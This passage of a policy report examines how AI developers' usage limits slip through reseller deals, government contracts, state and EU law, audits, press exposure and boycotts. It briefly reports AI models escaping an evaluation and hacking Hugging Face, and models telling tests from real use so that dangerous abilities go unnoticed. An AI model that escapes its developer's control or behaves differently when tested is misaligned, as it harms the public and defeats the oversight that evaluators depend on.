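| Pay | The developer's staff earn nothing on the deal until it passes review | The reseller's staff earn commission regardless |
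| Staff reports | A worker at the reseller can report to the developer | Only the developer's employees can use the system |

The eight checks are weaker together than they look, because five of them depend on the developer hearing about the request. The release gate, contract approval, the register, the board committee and the developer's pay rules all fail if the reseller says nothing. If each check had an even chance of catching the request and worked independently, all eight would miss it only once in 256 times. Without those five, the remaining three would all miss it one time in eight, and even that assumes the developer has a right to inspect the reseller and take complaints from its workers.

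The most valuable measure is therefore a contract term that forbids the reseller from reducing monitoring without the developer's written consent. The reseller then has to bring any request for less monitoring to the developer before the sale, while the other checks can still affect the terms. The developer should also be able to detect a breach, for example through an automatic signal that the monitoring is running, which need not reveal what the ministry typed.

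Consenting to an exemption might sometimes be right. A ministry has legitimate secrets, and a developer could agree to let reviewers with security clearances read the records inside the ministry's network, as long as the reviewers can report violations and the exemption expires after a year. A salesperson and a ministry official could not have arranged this on their own, and the safety staff could arrange it only if they learned of the request before the reseller signed.

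## Can law, auditors and customers close the gap?

A developer that learns about a risky sale can still allow it. Outsiders can make that choice more expensive, and evidence from other industries suggests when this works.

### Self-regulation without penalties

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with a program called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify how much a company had to cut its pollution. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and nobody outside had to check. One of the association's board members called its approach to members that fell short a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had expelled none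 of them.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the Responsible Care program reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions data that factories had to report to the US Environmental Protection Agency from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level predicted by its size and line of business. In 1990, 130 of the firms belonged to the program. These were mostly large companies and owned about a third of the facilities.

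Members polluted more than similar non-members when the program began, and afterwards they improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. They are therefore cautious about claiming that the program slowed members' improvement, but more confident that it did not speed it up. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over these years, so a member could truthfully report great progress that the program had not caused.

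King and Lenox contrast this with the nuclear industry's association, which had a federal regulator behind it. The association twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. They suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry but can see what each company does. The chemical industry later moved in this direction. By 2002 it had replaced its old codes and added a security program with outside verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

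Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

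This suggests that regular inspection of AI companies may do more good than an occasional threat, and that the companies with the worst records are the least likely to reform themselves. But model misuse is much harder to measure than emissions, so an AI regulator would find it harder to become an informed outsider.

### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to meet them. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon signed the code, but Meta refused.

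| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Can a regulator enforce the company's own framework? | Yes | Yes | Indirectly, since signatories promise to follow theirs |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
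| Sales through partners | Binds the developer | Binds the developer, not a company that only hosts or builds on its model | Binds the developer, which must also document the model for companies building on it |
| Sales to governments | Excludes risks from lawful federal activity and yields to conflicting federal contracts | Excludes risks from lawful federal activity | Excludes AI systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes |

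California's *SB 53* (2025) makes a large developer liable if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". This makes voluntary promises legally binding, but the company still decides much of what it promises. It can also change the framework, so a company that expects to break a rule can weaken it first, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The law covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Mass surveillance is not on the list. Most of the limits disputed in the Google and Pentagon cases are in usage policies or principles, and the state could enforce them under this provision only if a company had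 put them in its framework.

#### Partners and federal agencies

SB 53 counts a model as deployed when the developer makes it available to a third party for use, modification or combination with other software. This clearly includes cloud providers and integrators. If a developer promises in its framework that someone will monitor every deployed model, California could enforce that promise even when another company runs the model. The state could act only against the developer, because the duty to follow the framework does not pass to the other company.

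Developers also have to publish any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses" of a new model. That phrase covers the standard usage policy but not a waiver for one customer, so two companies could publish identical restrictions even if one had exempted every government agency it served.

Federal contracts are largely outside SB 53's reach. The law excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. If a developer's safety framework promised a filter against questions about biological weapons, but its Pentagon contract required it to remove filters on request, the contract would prevail.

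As worded, this clause applies only to contracts the developer itself has signed. An agency that buys a model from an integrator has no contract with the developer, so California might have slightly more power over that sale than over a direct one. New York's law excludes lawful federal activity in the same words, but the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* lists exceptions only for academic research and a public computing consortium, not for federal contracts.

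#### Fines and enforcement

In 2025, several developers signed Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each. A $1 million fine is 0.5 percent of that maximum, so it would do little to deter a company that compared only the fine with the contract. Repeated violations would cost more, and a public finding that a company broke the law could hurt it more than the fine.

Both legislatures reduced the penalties before the laws took their final form. California cut the top fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. New York cut its fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

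New York has an advantage over California because its Department of Financial Services will have a dedicated AI office with broad power to write rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The office could perhaps use that power to ask how a developer's safeguards apply to each sales channel. Developers will have to report serious incidents to the office within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The federal government may challenge both state laws, because President Trump has ordered agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

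SB 53's special protections for staff who report violations cover only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A manager who sells to government customers and notices that a contract omits a safeguard would probably not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the manager for reporting a violation of SB 53, but not necessarily for reporting a breach of the company's usage policy.

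#### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 had its first big test in 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the incident, and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. Legislators had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. For example, a model's escape from control is reportable on its own only if someone dies or is injured.

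OpenAI opposed SB 53 but later asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company may have good reasons to want a stricter law after an accident, since the law would also bind its competitors.

In September, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 more directly. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, and the group said it had not done so for its latest releases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The law makes such failures easier to spot because outsiders can check whether a company has published the reports its framework promises. They can't check a confidential contract this way.

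The European rules give regulators more power than California's law does. The European Commission can demand information from a developer, evaluate its model and require it to reduce a serious risk. It can therefore object that a safeguard does not work, whereas California's law mainly requires companies to do what they promised. But the European rules exclude military systems, so they do not cover many of the sales where usage limits matter most.

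### Suits over misleading safety claims

Older laws against deception apply whether or not a company has a safety framework. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, Tech Policy Press reported, alleging that it had falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. California sued in November over how OpenAI developed the models themselves. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state also calls the company a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that interferes with the community's rights.

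Before it sued, California opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). A subpoena can require a company to hand over internal messages and contracts that journalists cannot demand. The allegations remain unproved, and they concern consumer safety and testing rather than terms that sales staff negotiated with governments or partners.

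Deception law could still reach some of those sales, because it depends on the impression a company gives as well as what the company's rules literally cover. OpenAI's old military ban, for example, apparently never covered Microsoft's customers. If ordinary readers would have thought it did, a prosecutor could argue that OpenAI misled them by not saying that those customers were exempt. The prosecutor would still have to show that the omission mattered to the people the law protects.

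SB 53 adds a narrower rule against materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A company might therefore escape liability if its head office honestly but wrongly believed that sales staff were following the framework, and many gaps between policy and practice arise this way.

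The threat of such suits gives a company's lawyers another reason to prefer vague promises, like the "may consider" clauses in some safety frameworks.

#### What investors can enforce

Securities law penalizes false statements to investors, but only if they are material, meaning a reasonable investor would consider them important. This is a problem for the CloudEx complaint against Google, because the account was trivial to a company of Google's size. Investors might still care about a broken ethical promise because it could damage Google's reputation.

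Usage limits are material for Anthropic, which went public in 2026, because its dispute with the Pentagon put so much revenue at risk. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over a material misstatement in its offering documents without proving intent to deceive. A newly public developer therefore has a strong reason to describe its government business and usage limits accurately.

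Securities law requires only that what a company tells investors be accurate. A company that told them it would sell its models to any army for any purpose would meet that requirement. Shareholders may object to a limit that loses the company a large contract, so going public could make its disclosures more reliable while increasing the pressure on safety staff.

### What outside auditors could check

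Neither California nor New York requires an outside audit. California dropped a plan to require independent audits starting in 2030, and the final RAISE Act also omits them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Under both laws, a large developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors and report how much they were involved with each new model, though it could apparently comply by reporting minimal involvement.

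The European code goes further and generally expects independent evaluators to test the riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. In the United States, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a federal discussion draft from June 2026, has a section on audits by independent verification organizations.

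These evaluations mostly concern models, which are hard to test reliably. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Checking a sample of contracts is technically much simpler, and an internal auditor could also do it.

An auditor would probably find a common failure with a modest sample. If 5 percent of a developer's contracts lack the required usage policy, a random sample of 60 contracts has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one of them.

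Random sampling is likely to miss rare but important contracts. If a developer has 2,000 contracts and three of them remove safeguards for military customers, a sample of 60 has only about a 9 percent chance of including even one of them. An auditor should examine every contract with a military, police or intelligence customer and sample the rest. These are also the contracts that the developer and its customers most want to keep secret, and the auditor may need a security clearance to read them.

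An outside auditor has less to fear from the head of sales than an internal auditor does, but the company usually chooses and pays the outside auditor. Andrew King, one of the two researchers on Responsible Care, later emphasized impartial evaluation as well as outside pressure, according to *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business. A regulator could help by choosing the auditor or receiving the full report. Otherwise, a developer could limit the audit to the sales channels it controls best.

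### When the government is the customer

Governments also buy AI, and as buyers they can weaken the commitments that other officials are trying to enforce. The Pentagon already requires "any lawful use" terms and, since the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, can exclude a supplier that refuses. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for much of the civilian government, proposed similar terms for its AI contracts.

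If civilian agencies widely adopted such terms, the effect could be larger than the Pentagon's. These agencies buy many of their AI services through resellers, and a reseller can't promise every lawful use unless the developer allows it. The customer's conditions would then reach the developer through the reseller, the reverse of a flow-down term, which passes the developer's limits to the customer.

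Civilian agencies share some of the Pentagon's reasons for wanting uniform contract terms, and a supplier's policy may also conflict with an agency's legal duties. But an agency that buys software to summarize public comments does not need the right to use it for surveillance. A narrower term could guarantee the agency's planned uses and let the developer keep its limits on other uses.

State law does little to help developers refuse a contract term. A company cannot tell the Pentagon that SB 53 forbids it to accept the term, because the contract overrides SB 53 where the two conflict. Competition adds to the pressure to accept, since an agency can turn to another developer that has already agreed.

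### How reporters got Microsoft to enforce its terms

Press reports can give a company information that its own reviewers missed, and a reason to act on it. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a vast scale. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

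In May 2025 Microsoft announced that it had reviewed its work for the Israeli military and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the Guardian's report, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for another review. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including details of the Israeli ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry.

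Microsoft did this without reading the customer's data. Its reviewers used the company's own records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages. Cloud providers often argue that they cannot police customers whose data they may not inspect. Google's staff had foreseen this difficulty with Project Nimbus. Microsoft's review suggests that billing records and correspondence can be enough to enforce a rule, at least when somebody has described what to look for.

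The rule covered this customer, and by Microsoft's account there was enough evidence of a violation to act. It is harder to say whether Microsoft's commercial staff had ignored the rule before then, because that depends on what they knew about the recordings. The company's ordinary controls were at least ineffective in this case, since the earlier review had not led it to cut off the unit.

Enforcement had limited effect on the surveillance. Microsoft kept its other business with the Israeli military, and the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 planned to move the recordings to AWS. A company can stop its services from supporting a forbidden use, but a customer with other suppliers may be able to continue that use.

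The case also depended on people willing to leak documents and reporters able to check them. Few customers will get such attention, so a company that waits for a newspaper to find violations will enforce its terms mainly against notorious customers.

### The ChatGPT boycott

Consumers can punish a company much faster than a court can. A campaign to boycott ChatGPT gained support at the end of February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon just after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. Claude rose to the top of the free apps in Apple's US store. Within three days of signing the agreement, OpenAI and the Pentagon had added the stronger language on domestic surveillance to it.

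The timing suggests that public anger helped, but OpenAI also faced criticism from its own staff and from specialists who had read the published clauses. Nobody can separate the effect of subscriptions canceled in the boycott from that of this criticism, or of the company's wish to keep its employees.

The boycott did not make OpenAI give up the contract or the words "all lawful purposes". It also had little effect on the other developers that had accepted similar terms. OpenAI had published part of its agreement, which gave critics specific wording to attack, while a company that kept its contract secret gave them much less to criticize. If customers punish companies only for terms they can read, companies may publish less.

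Business customers have more power than individuals because they negotiate contracts and spend more. They could ask a developer to prove that its safeguards apply in every channel. So far, many have instead pushed for less monitoring, as when Anthropic's regulated customers objected to its 30-day storage rule. Their concern for privacy was legitimate, but it shows how easily customers' interests can conflict with a safety policy.

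### Which of the five findings each force can reach

| Outside force | Ignored rule | Uncovered channel | Granted exception | Revised rule | Ineffective rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | Yes, if the rule is in the framework | Only if the framework promises coverage | Only if it breaches the framework and no federal exclusion applies | Company must publish its reasons | Hardly |
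| EU rules | Yes, for serious risks | Partly | Partly, but not for purely military systems | Regulator can question the change | Yes, for serious risks |
| Suits over deception | Yes, if the company claimed to comply | Yes, if its promise misled people | Yes, if hiding it misled people | Only if the company misrepresented the change | Only if the company overstated its safeguards |
| Outside auditors | Yes, with access to contracts and settings | Yes | Yes | They can record it | Yes, if they test the safeguards |
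| Federal purchasing terms | No | No | They encourage exceptions | They encourage weaker rules | No |
| Press reports | Yes, after a leak | Yes | Yes, after a leak | Yes | Sometimes |
| Boycotts | If the public learns of it | If the public learns of it | If the public learns of it | Yes, if the change is public | Rarely |

Exceptions to a safety policy are hardest to oversee when they are in classified contracts. State law mostly doesn't cover them, an auditor needs the government's permission to see them, and an employee who leaks them may go to prison. Congress could set limits on the agencies themselves. Those limits would apply whichever company an agency bought from, so a developer would not lose a contract by insisting on them.

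The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, wants more transparency about AI companies' dealings with the Pentagon, Axios reported in April 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, wants Congress to verify AI systems before the Pentagon awards a contract. It also proposes a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, to give the human operator at least a few seconds to think before approving an attack. Five seconds is very little time to judge a target, but a legal minimum would be easier to check than a contract's promise of "appropriate" human control.
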